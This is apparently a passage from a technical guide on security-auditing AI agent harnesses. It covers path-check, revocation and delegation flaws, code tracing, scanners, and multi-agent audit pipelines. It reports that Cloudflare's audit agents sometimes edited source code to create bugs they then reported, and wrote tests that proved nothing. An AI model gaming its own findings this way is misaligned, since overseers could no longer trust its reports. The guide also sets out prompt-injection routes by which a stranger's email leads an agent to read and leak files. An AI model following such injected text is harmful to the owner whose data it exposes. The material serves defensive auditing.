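A stranger could exploit the flaw in the third row by sending an email that gets the model to request such a path. The sandbox around the command tool doesn't prevent this, because the harness itself opens the file and can read anything its user account can. The inventory wrongly listed the work folder as the limit of this tool's reach.

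The correct order of operations is:

1. Resolve the requested path to an actual location, and refuse if that fails.
2. Compare that location with the resolved location of the work folder, one folder name at a time so that a similar name doesn't match.
3. Open the approved location, without going back to the text the model wrote.
4. Confirm that the opened file is the approved one before returning its contents.

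Claude Code has a similar safeguard for paths that go through links. An allow rule applies only if both the requested path and the resolved file match, while a deny rule applies if either matches. When a tool opens the file, it checks that the path still leads to the approved location. Such checks are easy to get slightly wrong. Before version 2.1.268, some deny rules missed a file if the rule's path went through a linked folder and the request used the folder's real location.

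To catch the mail agent's flaw, the reviewer places a marker file containing a unique word outside the work folder, then has a script send the harness one read request for each row of the table. The harness fails if the unique word comes back. The test has to run the tool as well as the engine, because the engine's log would show only that it allowed a path beginning with the right folder. This test doesn't involve the model, so it can show that the defect exists but not that an email can trigger it.

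Step 4 is needed because a file can change after the engine has approved it, which is called a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. The gap may be a fraction of a second, or several minutes if a person has to approve the action. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), which is a different paper from Cartagena and Teixeira's, introduced a benchmark of 66 user tasks to study such flaws in agents. Its three countermeasures together reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12 to 8 percent. There has been little other work on these flaws, and a literature review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), lists only two papers in this category. The reviewer can test the mail agent by replacing an approved file with a link to the marker just before the tool opens it.

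### Do permissions follow a request into sub-agents and later steps?

When an agent hands part of a task to a sub-agent, the limits on the original request can be lost. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a main agent that summarises the user's task and passes part of it to a sub-agent. The sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user, so the tool can confirm that the call came from the right program, but not that anyone authorised it.

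*DelegateGuard* (2026) requires a sub-agent's permissions to be a subset of its parent's. In its example, the parent may summarise confidential contracts and send the result to the user or to an internal system. The parent can create a formatting sub-agent that may only rework the text and send it to the user. If the parent tries to let the sub-agent send the text to an outside web address too, the system refuses before the sub-agent starts work. The reviewer can try this in a test copy by having the parent grant a permission it lacks.

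Inheriting permissions can also be unsafe. In Claude Code, sub-agents inherit the main session's bypass mode, and Anthropic warns that a sub-agent may have different instructions and behave less cautiously than the main agent.

Limiting each agent's permissions to a subset of its parent's also doesn't limit what the agents can do in total. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a user authorises an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one. Neither has more authority than its parent, but together they can buy two items. To prevent this, the system needs a shared record in which the first purchasing agent reserves the only permitted purchase, so that the second can't buy another.

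### Does revoking access stop a running task?

A policy engine that checks permission only at the start of a task will keep allowing operations after the owner withdraws permission. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested 112 scripted operations whose authority had expired, changed or become impossible to confirm. A one-time check rejected none of them, and a fresh check before each sensitive operation rejected all 112. This result follows almost directly from how the two checks work. The fresh check still let legitimate work finish in all 32 comparison cases, which is a more informative result.

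Changing a rule or stopping a program may leave some of the work running. Claude Code applies a changed rule from the next tool call, so a call already in progress is unaffected. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) lists what can outlive the program that started it, including queued jobs, sub-tasks on other machines and credentials handed to other agents. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks using small programs without a model. In all six, at least one kind of cancelled tool call took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation.

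*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) points out that an owner can revoke access after the agent's last check, so the service that carries out the action has to check again when it acts. For the mail agent, that means checking just before the message is sent, since nobody can recall it afterwards. The reviewer can test this by approving a message, delaying the send tool by 30 seconds, and withdrawing the permission before the delay ends. If the message still reaches the test mailbox, the system failed to enforce the revocation.

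### Does the approval screen show what will happen?

A person can approve exactly the command they asked for and still get an unexpected result. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to deploy a project with a particular tool. The tool also overwrites a source file. In a second case, a database update has the side effect of deleting three tables. Claude Code's model reviewer allowed both commands, and a person who saw only the command text would have had little reason to object. The paper proposes giving the approver a short report of the command's effects. In both cases the report was enough to block the command, and the agent then found a safer way to finish the task.

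The screen may also leave out other actions. Five of Khan's six frameworks could pause for approval before an action ran. In all five, the pause held back only that action, and another action in the same step could take effect in the meantime. If the mail agent's model asks to send a message and fetch a page in one step, the owner might press "reject" and think she has stopped both. Khan says this differs from what the documentation leads people to expect, and leaves it to the maintainers to say whether it is a bug. Live models triggered it in 215 of 1,200 runs, but on more natural tasks they made their changes one at a time, so the problem may be rare in everyday use.

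Approvals that cover future actions need closer review. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow. To test the mail agent, the reviewer approves a long message, then compares the message that arrives in a test mailbox with the one shown on the approval screen. The test fails if the screen cut off part of the text or if the harness let the model rewrite the message after approval.

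### A decision table for the mail agent

A *decision table* lists the tools against the callers (the people, jobs or agents that can request an action) and gives the engine's answer for each pair. Suppose the owner adds a job that emails her a summary of her inbox at 6 a.m., and connects a second agent to manage her calendar. The reviewer fills in the table from the rules:

| Tool | Owner's chat | Morning job | Calendar agent |
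|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Allow | Allow | Allow for invitations |
| Read file | Allow in work folder | Refuse | Refuse |
| Fetch web page | Allow | Refuse | **No rule** |
| Run command | Ask | Refuse | Refuse |
| Send mail | Ask | **Ask and allow** | Ask |

No rule covers whether the calendar agent may fetch web pages, so the outcome depends on the engine's default. If the engine refuses by default, the worst result is a feature that doesn't work. If it falls back on the owner's permissions, a stranger could send an invitation that leads the calendar agent to fetch a web address containing details from the owner's other invitations.

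The morning job has two rules for sending mail. The original requires the owner's approval for every message, but she is asleep at six, so she added one that lets the job send mail without it. If the engine checks the "ask" rule first, her summary waits until she wakes up. If it checks the "allow" rule first, the job can send mail to anyone, and a stranger could email it instructions to send him the summary. She can fix this by replacing both rules for this job with one that allows mail to her own address and refuses everything else.

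The reviewer then fills in a second copy of the table by making each call in the test system. Any difference between the two copies is a candidate finding. This can reveal rules that look right but do nothing. For example, Claude Code accepts a rule that names its Write tool and a folder, but the rule never matches because Claude Code checks file changes only against rules written for Edit. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends tests that cover every rule, scenarios written by someone independent, and *mutation tests*, in which the tester alters a rule to see whether any test fails. If none does, the tests weren't properly checking that rule.

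### What a correct engine still lets through

*ToolGuardian* also warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into code, similarly notes that an engine without judgement carries out a policy's mistakes exactly as written. If the owner allows the agent to fetch any public page, an engine that always permits this is working correctly, even if the rule is a bad idea. A reviewer can find such rules only by asking what the owner wants to prevent.

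Two sensible permissions can also combine to cause harm. In the owner's chat session, the rules for reading mail and fetching web pages both pass their tests, yet a stranger's email could lead the model to read a private message and then leak it through a web fetch. Neither call needs approval, and no single cell in the decision table shows the problem. Five tools allow 25 sequences of two calls and 125 of three, so the reviewer uses the labels from the tool inventory to choose which to test first.

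Blocking such a sequence requires an engine that tracks earlier calls. *Sapien* (2026) describes one that updates its state after each completed call and uses that state to judge the next. The mail agent could have a rule that fetching a page needs approval once the agent has read any mail. The owner would then get many more approval prompts, since the agent often looks things up to answer her mail. Michael and Roesner note that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much.

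Permissions can combine across agents too. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining these combinations at the design stage to find those that need an approval step or narrower permissions. Even a well-chosen policy depends on the code that enforces it. None of the 21 permission systems Michael and Roesner surveyed came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct.

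## Reading the code from input to critical operation

The mail agent's file flaw came from two pieces of code that treated the same file path differently. A reviewer could have found it without running the code, because only a few lines lie between the model's request and the opened file. The reviewer would use *tracing*, which means following one value through the code and checking at each step what could have happened to it.

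### Forward from the input, backward from the operation

In a forward trace, the reviewer starts at an entry point with a value that an outsider can write, such as the body of an email, and follows it into every function that receives it. In a backward trace, the reviewer starts at a critical operation, such as the line that opens a file, and works back to find where each argument came from.

Forward traces branch quickly, since a harness may copy one email into a log, a search index and the prompt, but they can lead to a harmful operation missing from the list. Backward traces are usually shorter, because few lines in a program run a command or send data out. They can also lead to an entry point missing from the inventory.

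In an agent, both traces usually stop at the model. The forward trace ends where the email is added to the prompt, and the backward trace ends where the file path appears in the model's tool call. The reviewer connects them by assuming that anyone who can put text in the prompt can choose the tool and its arguments. This assumption overstates most attackers' control over the model, but a path that is safe under it stays safe when the owner switches models.

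At each step, the reviewer notes who controls the value, what checks it and what changes it. The order matters because changing the value after a check can invalidate the check.

A check may also test the wrong thing. Lv and colleagues traced a web address through Aider, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. One function finds the address in a message and asks the user to confirm the fetch, and another then requests the page. Neither checks whether the address belongs to an internal machine. Someone who wrote the project's README file could therefore supply an internal address, and Aider would request it once the user confirmed. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-10177.

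The reviewer also has to read how each check is called. In one of Aider's modes, one model plans a change and a second model edits the files. According to Lv and colleagues, the code that passes the plan to the second model sets an argument to false, which turns off validation of the first model's output. A reviewer who read only the validation code would assume that it ran.

### The mail agent's flaw, line by line

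Here is a shortened version of the mail agent's code, with line numbers:

```python
# harness.py
20  while True:
21      reply = model.generate(prompt)
22      if reply.tool_call is None:
23          return reply.text
24      prompt.append(run(reply.tool_call))

31  def run(call):
32      answer = policy.decide(call.tool, call.args)
33      if answer == "ask":
34          answer = ask_owner(call)
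35      if answer != "allow":
36          return "Refused"
37      return TOOLS[call.tool](**call.args)

# policy.py
12  WORK = "/home/agent/work"
13  def decide(tool, args):
14      if tool == "read_file":
15          if args["path"].startswith(WORK):
16              return "allow"
17          return "refuse"
        # rules for the other tools follow

# tools.py
8   def read_file(path):
9       with open(path) as f:
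10          return f.read()
```

The reviewer starts at line 9 of `tools.py`, which opens a file, and works backward:

| Place | What happens to the path | Who controls it | What checks it | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tools.py`, line 9 | The operating system opens it | Whoever supplied it | Nothing | The system follows links and steps up to parent folders |
| `harness.py`, line 37 | The harness passes it to the tool | Whoever supplied it | The answer from line 32 | Nothing |
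| `policy.py`, line 15 | The engine compares it with the work folder's name | Whoever supplied it | Only its first characters | Nothing |
| `harness.py`, line 21 | The model writes it | Anyone with text in the prompt | Nothing | The model can write any path |

The forward trace is shorter. When the model reads the inbox, line 37 returns a stranger's email and line 24 adds it to the prompt. The model reads the prompt at line 21, where the two traces meet. The table also shows the mistake, which is that the only check comes before the step that changes the path's meaning.

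The reviewer then writes up the finding so that someone who has never seen the code can check it:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Faulty check at `policy.py`, line 15; file opened at `tools.py`, line 9 |
| Cause | The engine compares the written path with the folder's name and never resolves it |
| Conditions | A stranger's text is in the prompt; the model requests a path outside the folder; the harness's user account can read that file; the settings are as shipped |
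| Consequence | The contents of a file outside the work folder enter the prompt |
| Boundary | The owner's rule limits this tool to the work folder, and the stranger has no right to read her other files |
| Not yet shown | That an email can get the model to make the request |

The consequence ends with the file in the prompt, because sending it to the stranger takes a second call, such as a web fetch. The reviewer should describe that call as a separate step with its own conditions. Otherwise, a maintainer who blocks web fetches might close the report and leave line 15 unchanged.

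### Where agent code breaks the trace

In ordinary software, a function runs because another line calls it, and the reviewer can find that line. In the mail agent, no line leads from an email to `read_file`, because the model picks the tool at run time. Lv and colleagues' main objection to static analysis is that it cannot determine whether the model's planning will ever reach a vulnerable tool. The reviewer makes up for the missing call by assuming that any text can lead to any tool, but this also produces candidates that no model would follow in practice.

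A second problem is that the harness looks up each tool by name in a table called `TOOLS` (line 37). A search for calls to `read_file` therefore finds none, and a reviewer in a hurry might mistake the function for dead code. To continue the trace, the reviewer has to find whatever fills that table. If an MCP server adds entries at run time, the code behind those tools may be on someone else's machine, in which case the trace ends at the connection.

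Prompts and configuration files can also change what an agent does without any change to the program. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a tool runs any expression it receives as code, a function pastes a user's text into the standing instructions, and a configuration entry starts an untrusted MCP server with permission to write anywhere on the disk. General-purpose scanners can catch the first problem but typically don't analyse the other two. A person who reads only the program files will also miss the third.

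### How Agent Audit automates the reading

Agent Audit, Zhang and colleagues' scanner, runs four kinds of check and combines the results under 57 rules.

The first check is data-flow analysis, which automates tracing. The scanner marks function arguments, model replies and incoming web requests as untrusted, then maps how each function passes them on. If it finds a route to a dangerous operation, such as running text as code or querying a database, it reports a candidate. The second check searches the files for credentials, using more than 40 patterns for keys and passwords. It discards matches that look too regular to be real secrets and assigns lower confidence to matches in test files. The third reads MCP configuration files for problems such as missing authentication or access to too many folders. The fourth looks for excessive privileges, such as a script that can gain administrator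 rights without a password.

The scanner gives each candidate a confidence score and hides candidates that score below 0.30. A dangerous flow inside a tool starts at 0.90, and one in an ordinary function starts at 0.55. If the code seems to make the value safe, the scanner multiplies the score by 0.20, so a flow in a tool drops from 0.90 to 0.18 and is hidden. The scanner counts a check of the value's type as a safeguard, but a command can be text and still be harmful, so this rule could hide a real flaw.

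The data-flow analysis also does not cross function boundaries, and the mail agent's flaw spans three functions in three files. At best, Agent Audit could flag line 9, but it could not connect that line to the check in `policy.py` or tell a good check from a bad one.

The 42 known flaws in Zhang and colleagues' test came from 22 prepared samples, in which experts had marked them. Besides the 40 that it found, Agent Audit raised six false alarms, which gives a recall of 95 percent and a precision of 87 percent. The false alarms came from rules that flagged safe MCP configurations. Semgrep and Bandit, a scanner for Python code, raised no false alarms but found far fewer flaws. The conference version of the paper breaks recall down by type:

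| Type of flaw | Number in the samples | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection and code execution | 19 | 100% | 47.4% | 57.9% |
| MCP configuration and components | 9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Data and authentication | 14 | 85.7% | 7.1% | 0% |

The general scanners did reasonably well only on the type of flaw that any Python program can have.

The developers seem to have extended the scanner's rules and the benchmark samples together. The agent-audit project page describes an earlier version with 49 rules, tested on 19 samples, with a recall of 94.6 percent (35 of 37 flaws found). In the later paper, Bandit's hits and misses also add up to 37 instead of 42, so its figures were probably carried over from the earlier test, though this makes little difference to the comparison.

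### The same scanner on whole applications

Lv and colleagues later ran Agent Audit on two complete applications and checked its reports by hand. It found no confirmed flaws in Langflow, a visual tool for building AI applications, and three in Aider. Their own system, AGENTLENS, which also runs the agent, found 11 confirmed flaws in Langflow and eight in Aider.

Part of the gap arises because prepared samples nearly always contain more flaws per line than real software does. Suppose a scanner finds 95 percent of flaws and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless places. In a set of samples with 42 flaws and 600 harmless places, it makes 40 correct reports and six false ones, for a precision of 87 percent. In an application with ten flaws and 20,000 harmless places, it makes nine or ten correct reports and 200 false ones, so its precision falls below 5 percent. The numbers of harmless places in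 this example are invented.

*HolmesGPT/holmesgpt — security scan* (2026) used a different scanner on HolmesGPT, an open-source agent for troubleshooting computer systems. The scanner produced 2,143 raw findings, about 2,000 of which belonged to one class of false positive. Leaving out test fixtures and documentation reduced the total to 144, including 17 related weaknesses in the project's automated workflows that the report describes as real.

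But false alarms can't explain why Agent Audit had no confirmed flaws in Langflow. A scanner with 95 percent recall should have found most of the 11 flaws that AGENTLENS found there. More likely, the applications contained different kinds of flaws from the samples. Agent Audit follows a value through only one function, but values in large applications often pass through many. Some of the flaws that Lv and colleagues count also have no dangerous line of code to flag. In one of the Aider cases, an attacker supplies a project's coding standard that leads the agent to write insecure database code. The defect is in how Aider treats the project's text, and some maintainers would dispute that it is a vulnerability.

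The two tests also use different standards. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a report is correct if it names the right file and line. Lv and colleagues asked whether the reported flaw could do harm in the application, so they rejected reports of dummy keys in test files. Agent Audit is supposed to assign lower confidence to such keys, so the result may depend partly on which confidence levels Lv and colleagues included.

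Both tests come from people with a product to promote. Lv and colleagues chose the applications, ran the competing tool and judged its reports, and they acknowledge that their configuration of it may have affected the comparison. They also don't say how many reports Agent Audit made, so readers can't calculate its precision. I would take the two results as evidence that good performance on prepared samples doesn't carry over to whole applications, but I wouldn't use them to rank the tools.

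*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) used manual reading and a scanner to find defects, not necessarily security flaws, in the simulated tools that researchers use to test agents. Manual reading uncovered seven of the paper's eight main findings. The scanner raised 23 flags, of which 14 were correct, and located 14 of 17 confirmed defects. Some of its checks were modelled on defects the researchers already knew about, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar code.

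A scan is still worth running because it takes so little time. Agent Audit scans 22,009 lines of Python in under a second, and most of the work is sorting the reports afterwards.

### How much do human reviewers miss?

Human reviewers also miss many flaws. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities*, a University of California, Berkeley dissertation, describes an experiment in which 30 hired reviewers read the code of a small web application with seven known flaws of three common types. No reviewer found all seven. Results varied widely, and neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more that didn't exist, so an auditor who chooses the reviewer with the fewest false alarms may get one who finds very few real flaws.

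Asking people to look for security problems makes a big difference. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 participants, most of them professional developers, a code change with two planted flaws. One exposed sensitive information through an error message, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

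| Instructions | Participants | Found the exposed information | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The last figure is calculated from the counts because the paper reports 28 of 41 participants as 61 percent, when it is about 68 percent. The paper also reports that reviewers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. In the table, the share of reviewers who found the flaw increased much more for one flaw and less for the other.

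The checklists produced no statistically significant improvement, even when tailored to the planted flaws. Some participants who missed the weak password protection said they didn't know MD5 was unsafe, and a checklist may not help with that. Others made assumptions about code they hadn't seen. One expected another part of the software to set the method, and another expected a separate security assessment. An auditor can deal with such assumptions by requiring the reader to name the line where the supposed protection happens.

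The experiment used a short code change, and more than two-thirds of the people who opened it never finished, so its percentages may not apply to a week-long audit of an agent. Observations of real projects point to similar difficulties, however. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) summarises a study of Chromium OS that compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. The chance of catching a defect rose with the length of the review and fell with the number of directories it covered. Flaws in agents often span several parts of the code, so reviewers may be more likely to miss them.

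*SeRe* (2026) cites research in which reviewers often flagged timing errors but missed two common web flaws, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. In both, outside input reaches an operation that treats it as code, which is what tracing is meant to catch. Another study cited in *SeRe* found that combining scanners increased the number of vulnerabilities detected, but 76 percent of the warnings were irrelevant.

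### When a search finds nothing

A search that returns no results may mean that the code is clean or that the search is broken, and the output looks the same either way. In *I let GPT and Claude independently audit my startup*, jacyjason describes a broken search in an audit of a personal-growth app. Claude Opus 4.8 used a malformed search pattern in its first pass, so part of the code appeared clear. The model found the mistake while checking another model's report, then confirmed five real issues it had missed. This is one developer's account of private code, so outsiders can't check the five issues, but the search failure is easy to reproduce.

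The mistake was in an "or" pattern, which searches for any of several words. This kind of mistake can happen when someone copies a pattern from one search program to another. Some versions of `grep` treat a backslash followed by a vertical bar as "or", while many other programs search for an actual vertical bar. A pattern meant to find every line that starts a program or opens a file might then match nothing, without an error message.

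A *positive control* guards against this. It is a test on something the reviewer already knows is there:

1. Choose a known example of what the search should find, or add one to a scratch copy of the code.
2. Run exactly the same search, in the same folders and with the same settings.
3. If the search misses the example, fix it and start again.
4. If it finds the example, record the pattern, the folders, the code version and the control along with the result.

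In the mail agent, a search for places that open files should find line 9 of `tools.py`. If it does, the search works for that spelling in that folder. It may still miss a library function that opens files under another name, or a folder that the search skips by default, so each needs its own known match as a control.

Scanners also need controls. In their demonstration of Agent Audit, Zhang and colleagues add and remove a single flaw to show how the output changes. A reviewer can do the same in a copy of the code under audit before relying on a clean report. A planted flaw can also test a human reader. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, 32 of the 33 people who did an ordinary review missed the exposed information, so an all-clear from any one of them would have been weak evidence that the code was secure.

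### What reading can prove

Reading can prove that a check is absent from a particular code path if the reviewer reads every line between the input and the operation, along with every function those lines call. For the mail agent, this takes a few minutes and shows that nothing resolves the file path before line 9 opens it. In a large application, the reviewer may have to rely on searches to rule out a check elsewhere, and the claim is then only as reliable as the controls for those searches.

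Proving that no dangerous path exists is harder than finding one. The reviewer would have to know every entry point, every tool and every way the code can connect them, including tools that appear only at run time. A report can therefore honestly claim only that the reviewer found no such path in the named version using the listed searches.

Reading the code also can't show how likely the attack is to work, because that depends on whether the model takes the path. With the same code, a stranger's email might lead one model to request the file on the first attempt and fail every time with another. The faulty check at line 15 is worth fixing either way, since the owner may switch models.

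## Dividing the audit among several AI agents

One person or one AI agent can trace the mail agent's file flaw in a single sitting by reading three short functions. Auditing a harness of 100,000 lines involves thousands of similar traces. That is too much for a single AI session to do well, so companies that audit code on a large scale split the work among many agents with narrow tasks.

### Why one long session falls short

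A model reads text in small pieces called *tokens*, and its *context window* is the number of tokens it can take in at once. Tellier and Vincent (2026), in *The Augmented Auditor*, estimate that about 3.5 MB of raw code fills a window of one million tokens. At 40 characters a line, 100,000 lines of code come to 4 MB, so the code alone exceeds that window.

When the context window fills up, the harness usually *compacts* the conversation by replacing earlier parts with a summary, which may leave out a suspicion from the first hour. *Project Glasswing* (Cloudflare, 2026) reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model on more than 50 of Cloudflare's own code repositories. It estimates that one session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the places worth attacking before compaction begins. The estimate comes from experience, not measurement, but even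 if the true share is 100 times higher, the session leaves most of those places unexamined before compaction.

Coding agents also tend to follow one hypothesis at a time. This works for fixing a bug, but an audit has to check for many flaws in many places. Cloudflare found that a model searches without focus when it is told only to find vulnerabilities in a repository. It does better when it is asked about one class of flaw in one function and told what the trust boundary is and what other agents have already covered. Without such guidance, the model also tends to look for more of the kinds of flaw it has already found.

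### The usual pipeline

Most multi-agent audits have the same five stages, though some put disproof before the removal of duplicates. On the mail agent, they might go like this:

| Stage | What happens | On the mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Agents describe the system, its entry points and its trust boundaries | They draft the two lists, and the reviewer compares them with the running copy |
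| Hunting | Each agent looks for one class of flaw or searches one area | The path-handling agent reports line 15 of `policy.py`; the agent assigned to file tools reports line 9 of `tools.py` |
| Removing duplicates | Reports with the same cause become one record | One fix would close both reports, so they are a single flaw |
| Disproof | A validator looks for anything that blocks the attack | It considers the sandbox, but the sandbox covers only the command tool |
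| Human review | A person checks the boundary and the evidence | The owner's rule limits the tool to the work folder, so the candidate goes on to a test |

Even on code this short, the stages help because the validator starts without the hunter's reasoning and has to find the relevant lines itself.

Several free tools follow this pattern. Help Net Security's *OpenHack* (2026) describes a project from the security firm Hadrian in which a person approves each move to the next phase. Help Net Security's *AgentGG* (2026) describes a scanner with more than 100 specialised agents. It first surveys the repository, then skips agents that don't apply, such as those for programming languages the repository doesn't contain. An optional validation stage can label a finding "uncertain", which is more useful to a reviewer than a forced yes or no. Philip Garabandic, the lead maintainer, says cheap models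 can find exposed keys and SQL injection, but complex flaws need better models. Google has released a framework called Mantis that covers the stages from finding a flaw to fixing it. According to InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026), Google built it to reduce the false and invented findings that AI scanners produce.

### How Cloudflare's audit grew out of a single session

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of such a system. The company started with a *skill*, a file of saved instructions for an agent, which was about 450 lines long. The skill ran seven phases in one session:

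1. Three agents study the code in parallel and describe its architecture.
2. One hunter for each class of attack tries to break the code.
3. Validators try to disprove each finding.
4. The skill turns the surviving findings into a report for people.
5. It also saves them in a data file, and an ordinary program checks the file's format.
6. A fresh agent checks every finding against the source code again.
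7. The skill submits the remaining findings to a central system.

Cloudflare measured coverage and found that one run caught only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and that these tended to be the simpler ones. The run's recall, meaning its share of all the bugs in the code, may be lower than 50 percent, because a comparison between runs of the same skill leaves out any bug that every run missed. For example, if the code contains 100 bugs and three runs together find 40, a run that finds 20 has half of the combined total but a recall of only 20 percent. Cloudflare claims no recall figure for its later system either.

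The session also ran out of context after about an hour, lost everything if it crashed, and could not follow a flaw from one repository into another. Cloudflare therefore turned each phase into a separate agent and stored the results in a database. Each agent uses less than a quarter of its context window, and a crash wipes out only the task in progress. The change took about six weeks, after which the system could scan 128 repositories.

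Some additions deal with uneven coverage. The system divides each repository into a grid of code areas and attack classes, much like the mail agent's grid of entry points and tools, and creates new tasks for cells that have had little attention. A hunter that notices something outside its assignment can start another agent to pursue it. If a hunter finishes without any findings, the system marks the task as shallow and runs it again, because an empty result can mean that the search failed. Code searches need positive controls for the same reason. The service that runs the model sometimes returns an error message as ordinary text, and the harness can then record a failed task as a clean result. But repeating every empty search also gives the agents more chances to report false findings, which the validators then have to catch.

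Cloudflare also gave its hunters access to Semgrep, but in a month they never used it and instead read and ran the code. Tellier and Vincent recommend nearly the opposite approach, in which CodeQL, a static analysis tool, first turns the code into a searchable database and picks out candidate paths, and the model then reads only those. This costs less per flaw and gives the same search results every time, but the model may never look at a flaw that CodeQL can't describe. Neither source compares the two approaches on the same code.

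### Stopping agents from approving their own mistakes

Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code to make an exploit work, then reported the bug they had just created. Others wrote tests that proved nothing, such as showing that a function for running commands can run a command. The company now applies four controls before a finding leaves the discovery system:

- The hunter has to state who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw crosses or which assumption it breaks.
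- The hunter supplies a test that demonstrates the flaw on an untouched copy of the code.
- Ordinary code checks that the cited files, lines and functions exist. The original skill checked only the format of the data file.
- A validator with a different prompt tries to disprove the finding and cannot file findings of its own.

The mechanical check takes little compute and catches invented locations, but a report can cite a real line and misunderstand it. In the mail agent, a report citing line 15 of `policy.py` would pass this check whether it called the line safe or unsafe, so the validator has to work out what the line does. The validator can't file findings of its own, so it only judges the reports it receives, and nobody has to set up a second validator to check flaws it might have added.

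Surviving findings go to a second system, which runs on a different model. It removes duplicates, judges whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the live service, and drafts a fix for a person to review. Checking every pair of the 13,841 findings for duplicates would take about 96 million comparisons, so ordinary code makes a short list of similar findings, based on details such as the files and trust boundaries involved. An agent then decides which of them a single fix would resolve.

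| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the discovery system | 20,799 |
| Left after its validation | About 12,057 |
| In the second system, including findings from another harness | 13,841 |
| Removed there as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside as low risk or assigned to the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

The 7,245 findings include configuration errors and risks in outside libraries, which Cloudflare ranks separately from flaws that an attacker could trigger over the internet.

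Over time, the share of candidates that validators rejected fell from 40 to 11 percent. Cloudflare credits better information from the mapping stage, which is plausible, but the rate would also fall if the validators became less strict. An auditor could distinguish the two by regularly adding candidates known to be false and counting how many the validators reject.

Cloudflare describes the second model as an unbiased third party. A different model may well catch mistakes that the first would repeat, and the company says different models find different bugs in the same code. But two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, and Cloudflare publishes no comparison between validating with the same model and with a different one. All of its figures are self-reported, and it now offers customers a related service.

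### Where Mandiant and GitHub put the human check

Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) describes the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness, a system used by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A group of agents writes a threat model, and a consultant checks it before anything else happens. Human review makes sense here because a mistake in the threat model would affect every later agent, just as a missing row in the tool inventory would.

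Next, agents running on a small, cheap model list the entry points in every file. For each entry point, another agent gathers the relevant permission checks and other code, which may be several files away. The harness then assigns two agents to analyze it. One checks who can reach the function and whether they should be able to, and the other traces whether the input reaches a dangerous operation. For the mail agent, the first would check whose text can lead to a file request, and the second would trace the path from the model's request to line 9.

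Several validators examine each candidate at a high *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more varied. A final agent reads their reasoning and verdicts, then decides whether the candidate is confirmed, disproven or outside the threat model. A consultant then tries to reproduce each confirmed exploit in running software and discards those that fail. The high temperature makes identical answers less likely, but it doesn't give the validators knowledge that the model lacks. The consultant's test is the stronger check because its result doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

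Google Cloud says the harness found more than 100 genuine critical vulnerabilities in two days while Mandiant was investigating the theft of a company's source code. Over ten months it produced tens of thousands of findings, which led to 12 CVE identifiers, with about a dozen more pending. Much of the code belonged to private clients, and flaws there would rarely get a CVE, so the low CVE count doesn't show that most findings were false. Mandiant built its own flawed programs to test the harness, because a model may have seen the answers to public tests during training. Consultants confirmed that each planted flaw was exploitable. Testing on known flaws is the right way to measure recall, but Google Cloud gives no scores.

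GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* gives more detail about false alarms. GitHub Security Lab, the company's research team, divides an audit into *taskflows*, files that list tasks for a model to perform in order. The model first splits a repository into components and records what each is for, who can send it input and what an ordinary user may do. In the second stage, it suggests likely types of flaw without checking them. In the third, it checks each suggestion with a fresh context and stricter instructions. The researchers had to tell the model not to start auditing during the suggestion stage. They also told it that finding nothing was an acceptable result.

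On more than 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users, the results were as follows:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Suggestions | 1,003 |
| Flagged as vulnerable by the audit stage | 139 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 91 |
| False alarms, according to manual review | 20 |
| Real but of low severity | 52 |
| Serious enough to report | 19 |

Precision is 78 percent if every real flaw counts as a success, but 21 percent if only flaws worth reporting count. None of the 20 false alarms was entirely made up. The model had typically missed a second login check or a web browser protection that the code doesn't show.

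GitHub presents the serious flaws it found as evidence that the audit stage is not too strict. These findings show that some real flaws pass the stage, but not how many real flaws it rejects. The stage rejected 864 suggestions, and GitHub does not report manually checking a sample of them.

One example shows what an agent can add to a scanner. In part of the chat program Rocket.Chat, the code started a password check but didn't wait for the result. The programming language treats an unfinished check as true, so the program accepted any password. Nothing on the faulty line looks dangerous, and the agent had to follow the check through more than one file, which Agent Audit's data-flow analysis can't do. The researchers confirmed the flaw by logging in to a test copy.

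### Anthropic's experiment with 45 agents

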